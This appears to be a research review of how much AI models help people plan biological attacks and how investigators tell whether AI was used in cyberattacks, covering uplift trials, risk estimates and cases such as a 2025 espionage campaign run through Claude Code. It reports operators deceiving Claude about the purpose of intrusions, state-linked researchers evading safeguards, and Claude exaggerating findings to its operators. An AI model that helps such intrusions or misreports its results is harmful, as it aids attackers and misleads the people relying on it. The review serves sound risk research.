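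On most of the tests that the researchers also gave to models alone, the best model scored higher than novices using AI. On one molecular biology test, the model scored 49%, novices with AI scored 25%, and experts scored 33%. The novices may have done worse because they could not tell when to trust the models.

AI gave no advantage on a long virology exercise, where the AI group scored 53% and the internet group 58%. The researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper, and they suspect this removed much of the work that AI would otherwise have done. If so, part of the gain on the other tasks came from finding the right information quickly. But the result is hard to interpret because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to help.

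### Why the gains shrank in the laboratory

The choice of models cannot explain much of the gap, because both studies used OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The gap may also be smaller than it looks, because the two studies' intervals overlap slightly. If the 5% accuracy without AI is treated as exact, the interval in the computer study corresponds to an increase of between 2.4 and 5.3 times, while the laboratory estimate runs from 0.74 to 2.62. AI probably still helped more in the computer study.

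One reason is that, in a test question, an expert has already noticed the problem, chosen the relevant facts and described them in technical language. A novice in a laboratory may not know that anything has gone wrong, or what to tell the model about it. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduced a test built on raw experimental data in November 2026, makes a similar criticism of older benchmarks, which often use charts and images selected for scientific papers. These are clearer than what people see in the lab.

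Laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, the skill people learn by doing a task or watching someone else do it. In the Cambridge trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped. Within the AI group, people who used the models more were not clearly better at growing cells.

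The models also gave bad advice. People in the AI group asked for their first materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) presents an analysis of the participants' conversations by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. The analysis found that the models had often been wrong, and that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice.

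A more accurate chatbot would change little if tacit knowledge were the only obstacle, but if wrong advice was also holding novices back, newer models could increase uplift even though novices are no more skilled at laboratory work than before. Rodriguez and colleagues studied advice, however, and a novice can still fail after receiving good advice, so only another laboratory trial would show how many more people succeed.

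Newer models still have trouble deciding on the next step in a research project. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects up to the point where the scientists had to make a decision, then asked the agents to propose the next step. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria, which the researchers based on the scientists' actual decisions. The agents usually understood the earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint was often enough to show that they had the knowledge, but a novice would not know which hint to give.

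Professional scientists seem to have a similar experience. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that a 2026 study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

### Plans on paper

In several trials, people were asked to plan an attack without carrying out any of it. In 2024, RAND compared plans from 15 teams and found no significant difference between those made with AI and those made without it. That year, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biology experts and 50 students and found that the model raised scores slightly but not significantly. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, because they tested models from 2023.

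Amazon has since run a much larger trial. For *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) recruited 527 non-experts, each of whom wrote a plan for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. The biology group had 139 participants, most of whom had taken at least one relevant university-level course but had not finished a degree in the subject. Some participants used an unnamed AI model that Amazon had not yet released, and experts scored the plans without knowing which participants had used it.

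The researchers counted a gain as "material uplift" only if, on at least one measure, it was statistically significant and equal to at least a tenth of the scale. The gain also had to appear both when people wrote a plan with AI from the start and when they used AI to improve a plan they had written the day before. Only the radiological plans met this test. Amazon then added safeguards in that area, and the model no longer crossed the threshold when Amazon retested it.

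In biology, the experts judged that 19% of the plans written with AI contained instructions as good as an expert's, but they found no material uplift. A model can therefore give some expert-level help without making plans much better overall. The strict definition of material uplift could also have excluded a moderate effect, because it did not count a gain that appeared in only one of the two comparisons.

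The second comparison is also flawed, because people revised their plans with AI on the second day but nobody revised a plan without it. Any improvement could therefore have come from the extra time. A finding of uplift required a gain in both comparisons, so this flaw alone could not have produced one. But because of it, the trial cannot measure how much AI helps someone improve an existing plan.

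### Trials with trained biologists

AI companies have also tested whether their models help people who already know biology. Anthropic publishes its results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany its models. In the trial Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to write, but not carry out, a complete laboratory procedure for a difficult virology task already described in the scientific literature. Graders looked for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

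This trial had 28 human participants. Six used only the internet, ten also used the older Claude Opus 4.6, and 12 used Mythos Preview. Secondary accounts often report 33 participants, which includes five automated runs in which Mythos Preview worked alone.

People with Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 for people with Opus 4.6. Anthropic reports that the Mythos group also did significantly better than the internet group, but nobody wrote a complete procedure. The automated runs averaged 4.0 errors, so the biologists did not improve on what the model could do alone.

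Some accounts of the trial give average scores of 0.64 with Mythos Preview and 0.37 with the internet alone. These scores are not in the text of Anthropic's results and seem to come from a chart. *Section 2*, an online summary of the same results, gives 0.27 for a control group. The 0.37 and 0.27 may describe different groups, because the chart includes an earlier trial of Claude Opus 4.5 with its own control group.

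Critical errors fell from 6.6 to 4.3 on average, but a procedure with four critical errors still fails. The gain would matter most to someone skilled enough to find and correct the remaining errors. The groups were also small, and there are signs that chance or differences in the conditions affected the averages. People with the older Opus 4.5 made 5.6 errors on average, fewer than those with Opus 4.6, although they also had four days instead of three to complete their 16 hours of work.

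Anthropic measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, before capable models were common, which is a sensible way to measure the total effect of AI. A regulator deciding whether to allow one more model would also want to know how much it adds to those already on sale. The comparison with Opus 4.6 is more useful for that question.

In June, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 with six two-person teams, each with a biologist and someone skilled at using AI. The teams had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist in plant disease did better than all three teams that had one. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

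This suggests that the model can make up for missing specialist knowledge, at least on paper. But with only six teams, those without a specialist would take the top two places one time in five even if the two kinds of team were equally good. Every team also used the model, so the exercise did not measure uplift directly. Measuring it would have required teams of both kinds to attempt the task without AI.

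Anthropic repeated the exercise with five teams for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September. This time the specialists did slightly better, although graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs. Seven of nine participants thought they could not have completed the task without the model, but nobody tested whether they were right.

In a separate exercise, biology experts tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help on a scale from 0 to 4. Their median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Biologists who had also tested Mythos 5 rated the newer model the same or lower. Reviewers found that the newer model often began with overoptimistic plans and corrected them only when challenged, so users who knew enough to object got better answers.

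### How old the tested models are

The table shows which models each trial tested and roughly how old the newest widely used ones were by December 2026.

| Trial | People and setting | Models | Age in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices in a laboratory | OpenAI o1 | 2 years |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices at computers | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and others | 1.5 years |
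| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices in a laboratory | o3, Gemini 2.5, Claude Opus 4 and others, with GPT-5 for the last two weeks | 1.5 years |
| Gupta and colleagues | 139 non-experts writing biological plans | Unnamed Amazon model | Unknown |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | 28 biologists writing procedures | Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview | 8 months |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | 5 teams writing plans | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 3 months |

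The best laboratory evidence therefore concerns models about a year and a half old, while the exercises with the newest models took place on paper and had no comparison group working without AI. Mythos 5.1 is no longer the latest version, as Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes its successor.

Models have improved a good deal in that time. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in virus research, novices with the models of 2025 scored 28%, and Mythos 5.1 alone scored 58%. The laboratory trial gives good reason not to assume that novices' laboratory work would improve as much, but it cannot rule that out. Active Site says it intends to repeat the trial as models improve. It would need more than four times as many people to detect a doubling of success on the same core tasks.

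## From trial results to the risk of a biological attack

Even a large trial of the newest models would not show how likely a biological attack is. A trial measures how much AI helps its participants with the tasks the researchers chose. The risk of an attack also depends on how many people would attempt one, how skilled they are, and how often they would fail at steps that researchers are not allowed to test.

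AI companies have had to set warning levels without knowing most of this. Anthropic, for example, decided in advance to treat a doubling of people's scores on a written laboratory protocol as a warning sign. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 raised scores by a factor of 1.97 in 2025, just short of that level. However, a doubled score does not mean that an attack is twice as likely, and there is no agreed way to convert a change in scores into a change in the chance of an attack.

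### What a trial leaves out

Suppose that, with AI, someone who tries to make a dangerous pathogen has a 2% chance of succeeding instead of 1%, and that one in ten of those who succeed then carry out an attack. The table applies these invented numbers to three scenarios that differ only in how many people try.

| Attempts per year | Attacks per year without AI | Attacks per year with AI | Attacks added by AI |
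|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | One every 10,000 years |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.002 | One every 1,000 years |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.02 | One every 100 years |

A trial would measure the same uplift in all three worlds, but the added risk is 100 times higher in the last than in the first. If each attack did $1 trillion of damage, the same model would add $100 million a year in expected losses in the first world and $10 billion a year in the last.

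AI could also change the number of attempts. Suppose it doubled each attempt's chance of success from 0.001 to 0.002, and also tripled the attempts from one a year to three because more people thought they could succeed. The expected number of attacks would then rise sixfold, from 0.001 to 0.006 a year. A trial cannot detect a change in the number of attempts, because the researchers decide who makes one.

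The effect on overall risk also depends on which steps AI helps with. If would-be attackers already complete the planning 80% of the time, perfect advice could raise that only to 100%, multiplying their overall chance of success by 1.25. If 5% of them complete the laboratory work, raising that to 20% would multiply their overall chance by four. Anterola and colleagues think that AI currently helps most with steps that depend on information, and much less with those that depend on materials or practical skill. Large gains on the information steps may therefore barely change the risk.

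They add two reasons not to rely on this too heavily. Some steps can be done in more than one way, and an attacker with two independent options that each work 10% of the time has a 19% chance of succeeding with at least one. Laboratory automation may also turn manual skills into problems that software can solve, so the estimates for the hardest steps need regular checking.

The figures for those steps are experts' guesses. In Amazon's trial, Gupta and colleagues asked specialists in biology and in terrorism how likely each written plan was to work. For biological plans made with AI, the lowest panel averages were 7% for releasing the agent and 2.6% for causing the intended 100 or more casualties. Nobody can check these estimates because nobody carried out the plans. They also apply only to someone who has already decided to attack.

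Cybercrime analysts can correct a bad estimate by comparing it with recorded breaches. Anterola and colleagues point out that biology has almost no comparable records, since sophisticated attacks hardly ever happen. They decline to give a figure for the risk of a biological attack.

### One attempt at a number

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Luca Righetti, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates the risk from one kind of attack, in which an individual or a group of up to five people tries to start an epidemic with an engineered virus. The estimate has six parts: the number of people at each level of training, the share who could make a virus, the share who would be caught or stopped, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that a release starts an epidemic, and the number of deaths.

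Righetti compared a world in which a future model coaches people through both the laboratory work and the planning with a world without such AI. The table gives the central estimates for three of the parts, with their product in the last row.

| | Laboratory biologists with PhDs | People with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
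| Share who could make a virus, without AI | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| The same, with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Would try in a given year, per million, without AI | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| The same, with AI | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Capable people who would try each year, without and with AI | 0.009 and 0.018 | 0.006 and 0.13 | 0.002 and 0.04 |

With all six parts included, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. These estimates are very uncertain. Righetti gave each part a range and ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which drew thousands of random combinations from those ranges. The resulting 90% range for the yearly chance with AI is 0.15% to nearly 13%, which overlaps with the range of 0.02% to 1.4% without AI.

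Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the work and made their own estimates. Their median estimate rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, fairly close to Righetti's. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because Righetti's figures may have influenced the reviewers, who had no record of past attacks to check their estimates against.

The AI scenario assumes a model that enables another 10% of science graduates to make a virus. The laboratory trial in Cambridge, which Righetti helped run, provides evidence on this assumption. Novices with AI were no more likely to complete the core tasks than novices without it, which makes a ten-point gain unlikely for the models of mid-2025. In an essay for METR, Righetti writes that the result surprised most specialists and led several to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. The trial also gave specialists a figure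 for what novices can do without AI, which they had disagreed about.

But the trial does not measure how many people would attempt an attack. Righetti's figure for science graduates without AI is three in 100 million a year. If the true figures for all three groups were ten times higher, the risk would be about ten times higher, whatever any trial found.

### Novices or experts

Most research so far has studied novices, because there are so many of them. Suppose one person in a million would kill on a vast scale if they could. That would be 300 people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among 200,000 biologists with PhDs. The biologists would need to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed to pose an equal danger. On this view, the main worry is a model that would give many unskilled people an ability that only a few specialists have now.

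Others argue that people with training will gain dangerous abilities first. They know what to ask, notice bad advice and can already do much of the laboratory work, so a model may only have to help them past one or two obstacles. If governments wait to act until novices succeed in a trial, trained people may already have had the same help for years. Supporters of this view also cite past attacks. The FBI's main suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with scientific training and by one estimate spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction. Its biological attacks failed, which suggests that even people with training and money can lack something that better advice might supply.

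In Righetti's figures, the risk of an attack depends on whom AI helps. There are about 133 science graduates for every PhD biologist, but Righetti assumes that without AI the biologists are 20 times as likely to be able to make a virus and ten times as likely to try. They therefore account for about half of the capable people who would try each year. In the AI scenario their share falls to about a tenth, because Righetti assumes that the AI model helps graduates far more. A different AI model that doubled the biologists' chance of success and helped nobody else would raise the total by about half, and a trial with novices would detect none of that increase.

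*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends reporting uplift separately for each kind of user, because results for one group cannot represent another. Lone attackers mainly gain information and still struggle with the physical work, while organised groups can divide the work among people with different skills. Laboratory insiders may already have access that others lack. State programmes already have so much expertise that AI may add little in percentage terms, but a small improvement to a capable programme could matter more than a large one to a beginner.

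There is much less evidence on trained people. A review of the literature in mid-2026 found 11 relevant uplift trials, none of which had measured how much AI helps trained biologists in a laboratory. Anthropic and OpenAI have run trials with experts, but those trials ended with a written plan or protocol.

### Comparing experts with themselves

Experts are harder to compare than novices. Two people who have never worked in a laboratory are about equally unskilled, but a biologist three years out of a PhD and one with twenty years of experience differ in skill. When groups are small, random assignment could easily put most of the better scientists in one group.

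Supporters of expert studies have therefore proposed a crossover trial, in which each expert does one task with AI and a different task of similar difficulty with only the internet. Half would start with AI and half without it, so that practice and tiredness would affect both conditions equally. The researchers would then compare each person's two results. For an outcome such as the time taken, this approximately reduces the number of people needed:

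people in a crossover trial = people in a trial with two separate groups × (1 − r) ÷ 2

Here r is the correlation between participants' results on the two tasks, which is high if the same people do well on both. If r is 0.6, a crossover trial with 40 experts is as precise as an ordinary trial with 200, which helps a lot when the participants are busy scientists.

The design poses a particular problem with AI, because someone who learns a better technique from the model in the first task can use it again in the second, when they are supposed to be working without AI. This would make the uplift look smaller than it is. Researchers could check for this effect by comparing the people who started with AI with those who started without it, but the result would be imprecise with such a small group.

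A measure of speed also has to be relevant to risk. If AI let experts finish a routine procedure in 40% less time, that would be useful to know, but it would not show whether anyone could now do something they couldn't do before. Righetti expects trials of truly new work to be much harder to design than the Cambridge one, because success is hard to define without an established procedure and the work itself may need strict oversight.

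### Why there are so few studies

The law forbids the most direct test, which would be to rehearse a complete attack and see how often it works. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans states from developing or producing biological agents without a peaceful justification, and many countries have made it a crime for individuals. Defensive research is legal, but in the United States, people need a government security check before handling the pathogens on a federal list of the most dangerous, so researchers could not simply give them to 150 volunteers.

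Secrecy limits what outsiders can learn from uplift studies. The details a regulator would most like to see, such as where people got stuck and which advice got them through, could also help an attacker. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people in the summer of 2025 who had run or were running uplift studies. The interviews covered 16 studies in biology and other fields, three of which researchers did not expect to publish, for commercial or security reasons. If studies that find large uplift are the most likely to stay secret, the published record is too reassuring. One interviewee complained that even when a company publishes a study, readers often cannot tell whether participants had a day or a week.

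Governments hold other relevant evidence, much of it classified. Police and intelligence agencies know about plots that never became public, and some have records of former state weapons programmes. Anterola and colleagues list restricted information and the small number of available experts among the obstacles to good expert estimates.

Money is a smaller obstacle to running such trials than it might seem. The Cambridge trial cost $1.9 million, according to Righetti, while one well-known biology benchmark cost an estimated $2.9 million. Detecting a doubling of success on the core tasks would take about 700 participants. At the same average cost per person, that trial would cost nearly $9 million, or possibly less because many of the costs are fixed. Righetti considers skilled staff, especially people who can run the operation, harder to find than money. Four people worked on the Cambridge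 trial for more than a year.

Developers released four new leading models while the trial was under way, and a company usually has only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Paskov and colleagues found that a model can also change during a study without the researchers' knowledge. In one case, a model began refusing requests it had previously answered. Developers could prevent such changes by keeping fixed versions available to researchers, but trials would still take just as long.

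Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year, separately from product releases, and using them to check what the quick tests of each new model mean. This is sensible for a model that a company can withdraw or restrict if a later trial finds a problem, but it does not work for an open-weight model, which people will already have downloaded. Righetti also wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, because safeguards can take months to build.

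Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said that biological data are uncertain and vary from place to place, which makes it harder to establish what people could do without AI.

Even a well-run trial can overestimate or underestimate how much AI would help attackers. Researchers can't recruit terrorists, and paid volunteers may be less determined and worse at using AI. For example, 40% of the Cambridge participants never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined photographs of their experiments. But the volunteers also had a fully equipped laboratory and no reason to hide. Righetti does not know which of these effects is larger. A trial also tests only one way of reaching a goal, as one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees stressed, so finding no uplift with that method does not rule it out with others.

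### What one company found in its records

Usage logs are a different kind of evidence because they record what working scientists ask for. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic described five cases of research that could support the development of biological weapons. It said that, to its knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before.

Three of the cases concerned viruses and two concerned toxins or venoms. All were dual-use, meaning the same work could serve medicine or weapons. In one virus case, Anthropic's safeguards blocked the requests that the company examined. In another, they limited a researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help over thousands of messages. In the third, Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application in about an hour. The safeguards allowed this because the project aimed to weaken a virus. They also allowed most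 of the toxin work by design, because they are meant to keep novices away from known weapons, and this was original research with largely medical aims.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential. The company does not say how many had this potential or how much similar research it may have missed, so the results cannot be used to calculate a rate.

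The company concludes that researchers linked to states of concern regularly evade its controls to use Claude for significant dual-use work, often knowing that the work is dual-use. The evidence supports that conclusion, at least for the cases described. It also shows that trained scientists, who were missing from the laboratory trials, already want Claude's help with such work. The company does not take the cases as evidence that Claude is contributing to an imminent biological threat, nor does it claim that any of the scientists meant harm.

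Their intentions are much harder to establish. Someone designing a vaccine and someone trying to make a virus more dangerous may ask identical questions about how the virus escapes the immune system. A person who states a wish to kill people is probably not very sophisticated. A skilled weapons scientist would leave out the purpose, and may not even know it. Most of the thousands of researchers employed by the Soviet programme Biopreparat believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

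Secretive behaviour is only weak evidence of harmful intent. Anthropic does not offer Claude in the countries concerned, so even a cancer researcher there would have to use a reseller or disguise their location. In one of the toxin cases, the researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague. That is more suspicious, but scientists also hide details from competitors. Anthropic thinks it will have to verify users and their institutions before giving them access to its strongest biological capabilities, because a filter that checks only the request cannot separate good uses from bad ones.

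### What better studies could settle

A larger repeat of the Cambridge trial with current models would show whether novices have begun to benefit in the laboratory. A crossover trial with biologists at several levels of experience would fill the largest gap in the evidence. Both should record results for each step, because an overall success rate does not show whether AI helped with the steps that stop most people. The detailed observation that Romero-Severson and colleagues favour would be most useful here, alongside a trial large enough to measure the effect.

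Experts would still have to estimate the probability of the steps that nobody can test. Anterola and colleagues want a shared exercise in which specialists give a probability for every step, with and without AI, and whose results all the companies use. Murray and colleagues have a method for combining such estimates while still showing how uncertain the experts are. The results would show which steps the experts disagree about, but estimates they agree on could still be wrong.

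A rough calculation shows how much laboratory studies could reduce the uncertainty in estimates of risk. Suppose the estimate of laboratory success could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction, the number of attempts by a factor of ten, and the chance of completing the remaining steps by a factor of five. If the errors are independent, they will partly cancel out, and the estimate of risk could be wrong by a factor of about 25. An excellent trial that reduced the first error to a factor of 1.5 would lower this only to about 17. Reducing the error in the number of attempts from a factor of ten to a factor of three instead would lower it to between 12 and 13.

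Analysts with access to police and intelligence files might achieve some of that reduction, and could publish a range without describing any plot. But the files cover only people who have already come to the authorities' attention. They cannot show how many others would try only after a model convinced them they could succeed.

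## How investigators tell whether AI was used in a cyberattack

Analysts have almost no biological attacks to study, but cyberattacks happen every day, and investigators can usually examine the victim's computers and often the attacker's software. Even so, it can be easier to name the attacker than to find out whether they used AI. When thieves took $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026, the FBI blamed North Korea within two days, but experts still disagree about what part AI played.

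### Working out who did it

Investigators identify attackers by comparing an attack with earlier ones. They look at its infrastructure, meaning the servers and internet addresses it came through, and at the attacker's tools, habits and choice of targets. Small details such as working hours can also help. Security Boulevard's *Can AI Solve the Hacker Attribution Problem?* describes a series of intrusions at the New York Times, linked to the newspaper's reporting on the finances of the Chinese leader Wen Jiabao. The activity began in the morning in East Asia, paused for tea and lunch, and stopped at the end of the working day. This pattern made it more likely that a government was responsible, but did not prove it.

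Each clue changes the odds that a particular group is responsible:

odds after the clue = odds before it × (how often the clue appears in that group's attacks ÷ how often it appears in other attacks)

Suppose the choice of target suggests a 20% chance that a certain state group carried out an attack, or odds of 1 to 4. The malware is very well made, as it is in 60% of that group's attacks but only 5% of everyone else's. This multiplies the odds by 12, raising the chance to 75%. If AI helps other attackers write equally good malware, so that 30% of their attacks use it, the same clue only doubles the odds, raising the chance to 33%.

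Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that sophistication had "stopped being a reliable signal" of who is behind an operation. In the cases it described, a politically motivated hacker with stolen access keys, several criminals and a state espionage operator had each attacked many victims. The company said such campaigns would have required many skilled people a year earlier. These were selected cases, so they don't show how often a lone attacker now looks like a state.

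AI also makes writing style a less useful clue, because an email that a model wrote may contain none of the attacker's habits. Investigators can use AI too. In one set of experiments, models identified the author of an anonymous passage from as few as 124 words, but they needed other samples of that person's writing, which investigators won't have for a new attacker.

An attacker's choice of targets should remain more useful for attribution, since AI does not change what a spy agency wants to know. Anthropic linked one group to Russian espionage partly because it targeted Ukrainian officials, European defence bodies and makers of military drones.

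### Evidence that the attacker used AI

The table grades six kinds of evidence by how much they can establish about a single attack.

| Evidence | Strength | If attackers move to open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| AI provider's logs | Strong | Disappears |
| Files from the attacker's own computers | Strong | Remains, when investigators can get them |
| Calls to a model during the attack | Strong for that step | Weakens, because no provider can identify the user |
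| Traces in the malware | Moderate if present, almost worthless if absent | Remains until attackers learn to remove them |
| Speed of action | Weak | Remains |
| Underground forums | Very weak | Remains unless attackers move to private channels |

Some malware calls a language model while it runs. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* gives the example of LAMEHUG, which prompts a model to write new code during an attack. A record of such a call is good evidence that AI did that part of the work. If a commercial provider runs the model, the provider may also know whose account made the call. If the attackers run the model on their own server, investigators may still see the call but have no provider to ask about it.

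Finished malware can contain signs that a coding agent wrote it. These signs don't prove that the attacker used AI, because criminals copy code from one another and from legitimate programmers, many of whom use AI. The absence of such signs is even weaker evidence that AI wasn't used. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) describes VoidLink, a malware framework that the company's analysts first took for the work of a coordinated team. Only a security mistake by the developer revealed that one person had built it with AI.

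Check Point Research advises analysts to assume that AI was involved in making malware even when they see no sign of it. That assumption may be prudent for planning a defence, but an analyst who used it to record AI use would count every malware attack as AI-assisted.

Speed shows that a computer was doing the work, but ordinary scripts are also much faster than people. If 95% of AI-run intrusions and 80% of scripted ones moved faster than a person could, seeing such speed would multiply the odds that an intrusion was run by AI rather than a script by only about 1.2.

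Forums where criminals trade tools and advice show which models they want and what they will pay, but the posts rarely concern an identifiable attack. They also come mostly from less capable people. Check Point Research found that skilled attackers who used AI in a disciplined way left far fewer traces on the forums.

Provider logs are the source of evidence most likely to become less useful. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* predicts that attackers will leave commercial services if any one of three things happens: open-weight models become about as cost-effective, safeguards on commercial models become too strict, or most attacks turn out not to need the best models.

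In early 2026 many criminals were trying open-weight models but finding them disappointing. One seller of hacking tools called running them locally "more of a burden than something productive". That judgement may already be out of date, and because it comes from forums, it is weak evidence about the most capable attackers.

### The November 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation that used Claude Code, its programming agent. Over the next ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation, banned the accounts it found, and notified affected organisations and the authorities. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025), published that November, attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions,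 chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed break-ins at a handful of them.

The operators chose the targets, built software that gave tasks to several copies of Claude, and deceived Claude about the purpose of the work. Claude explored the networks, looked for weaknesses, tested stolen passwords, and sorted the data it found. The operators stepped in at a few points to approve the move from scouting to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of what to take.

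Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, based on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the pattern of activity. At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, at several operations per second. Claude also read far more data than it wrote, which Anthropic took as a sign that it was analysing stolen information rather than explaining things to a person.

This is good evidence of automation, and since the records are of Claude's own activity, there is little doubt that a model was doing the work. The percentage is harder to interpret because Anthropic does not define what it is a percentage of. In one example from the campaign, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. The person contributed between 1% and 14% of the total time but made every decision to go ahead with a break-in.

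A count of requests can also overstate how much AI contributed to an attack's success, because it includes wasted work. Claude often exaggerated its findings. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

Many security specialists were unimpressed. Toby Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, pointed out that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are technical details, such as the attacking computers' addresses or the tools used, that other organisations can look for in their own records. Without them, an organisation could not tell whether the attackers Anthropic described had also targeted it. By contrast, the US cybersecurity agency and its foreign partners had recently published detailed indicators for another Chinese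 espionage campaign.

The criticism is fair, but indicators would not have shown whether Claude had sent the commands. A matching address could show only that the campaign had reached another victim. To check the 80–90% estimate, an outside examiner would need to see at least a sample of the logs.

Anthropic also gave no evidence for attributing the operation to China. It described the operation as well resourced and professionally coordinated, but later said that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of state involvement.

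Anthropic has since published more information that outsiders can use, besides its study of 832 banned accounts. Its September 2026 report names seven pieces of malware used by the Russian espionage group and has a section headed "Indicators of compromise". These details help defenders check Anthropic's claims about the Russian group, but not those about the 2025 campaign. They may not stay useful for long, because the group used AI to rebuild its malware automatically once security products recognised it.

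Anthropic also reported that the way of working it saw in 2025 had spread to every type of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals. If so, other companies should be finding similar cases, and some of those should provide evidence independent of Anthropic.

### When investigators recover the attacker's files

VoidLink left much better evidence because its developer copied the project to a server and left a folder open to the public. Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) reports that the folder contained source code, planning documents, and files in which TRAE, an AI coding tool, had saved parts of the developer's instructions.

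The documents set out more than 30 weeks of work for three teams, but the dates on the files showed that the project had begun in late November 2025 and was a working program of more than 88,000 lines by 4 December. The code followed the written instructions almost exactly. When analysts gave the same documents to a model in TRAE, it began to produce code that resembled VoidLink. Another security firm, Elastic, obtained part of the source code from a separate data dump and analyses it in *Illuminating VoidLink*.

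All this is hard to explain without extensive use of AI, though the conclusion that one person directed the work is less certain. The time saved is also unclear. Check Point Research later wrote that the work would normally have taken three teams 30 weeks, but that figure comes from the plan the AI wrote, and nobody measured how long human programmers would have needed. The files also cover only the making of the tool, so they do not show whether anyone used AI to break into a victim's network with it.

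A case in Mexico fills that gap. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, was looking for evidence of recent attacks when it found a hacker's conversations with Claude. The hacker had broken into Mexican government systems. According to Claims Journal (2026), the material was publicly available. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions* reports that the hacker wrote 1,088 prompts, which led to 5,317 commands over 34 sessions. If each prompt counts as one human action and each command as one AI action, the AI took 83% of the actions. That is within Anthropic's range for the 2025 campaign, but here a reader can see what the percentage counts.

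Schneier on Security's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* adds that Anthropic investigated Gambit's findings and banned the accounts involved. The attacker's files and Anthropic's response both indicate that AI was used, so its use is about as well established as it can be. Nobody has publicly identified the hacker.

Both discoveries depended on an attacker leaving material where others could find it, so this evidence leaves out more careful attackers. Check Point Research asks how many other sophisticated programs were generated by AI but left no files to show it.

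### The Binance theft

Investigators of the Binance theft have a named suspect but little evidence about whether AI was used. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, for the theft on 29 October. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* that the FBI also published a list of cryptocurrency addresses that held the stolen money, which lets other exchanges check payments against it. Several firms that trace cryptocurrency linked the theft to the same group. North Korea denies responsibility.

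Binance's account, described in AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), begins in June, when an engineer downloaded a tool the hackers had tampered with. In September, a second engineer installed malicious code after interviews for a job at a fake company. On 20 October, the attackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two other engineers' systems. They began draining the exchange's wallets nine days later.

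It is therefore reasonable to say the attack involved AI, but the AI belonged to the victim. Binance listed "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques. The phrase could mean anything from a model that carried out the attackers' commands to a program from which they stole a password. AI also served as bait. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the engineer in June had been trying to install a popular AI coding tool.

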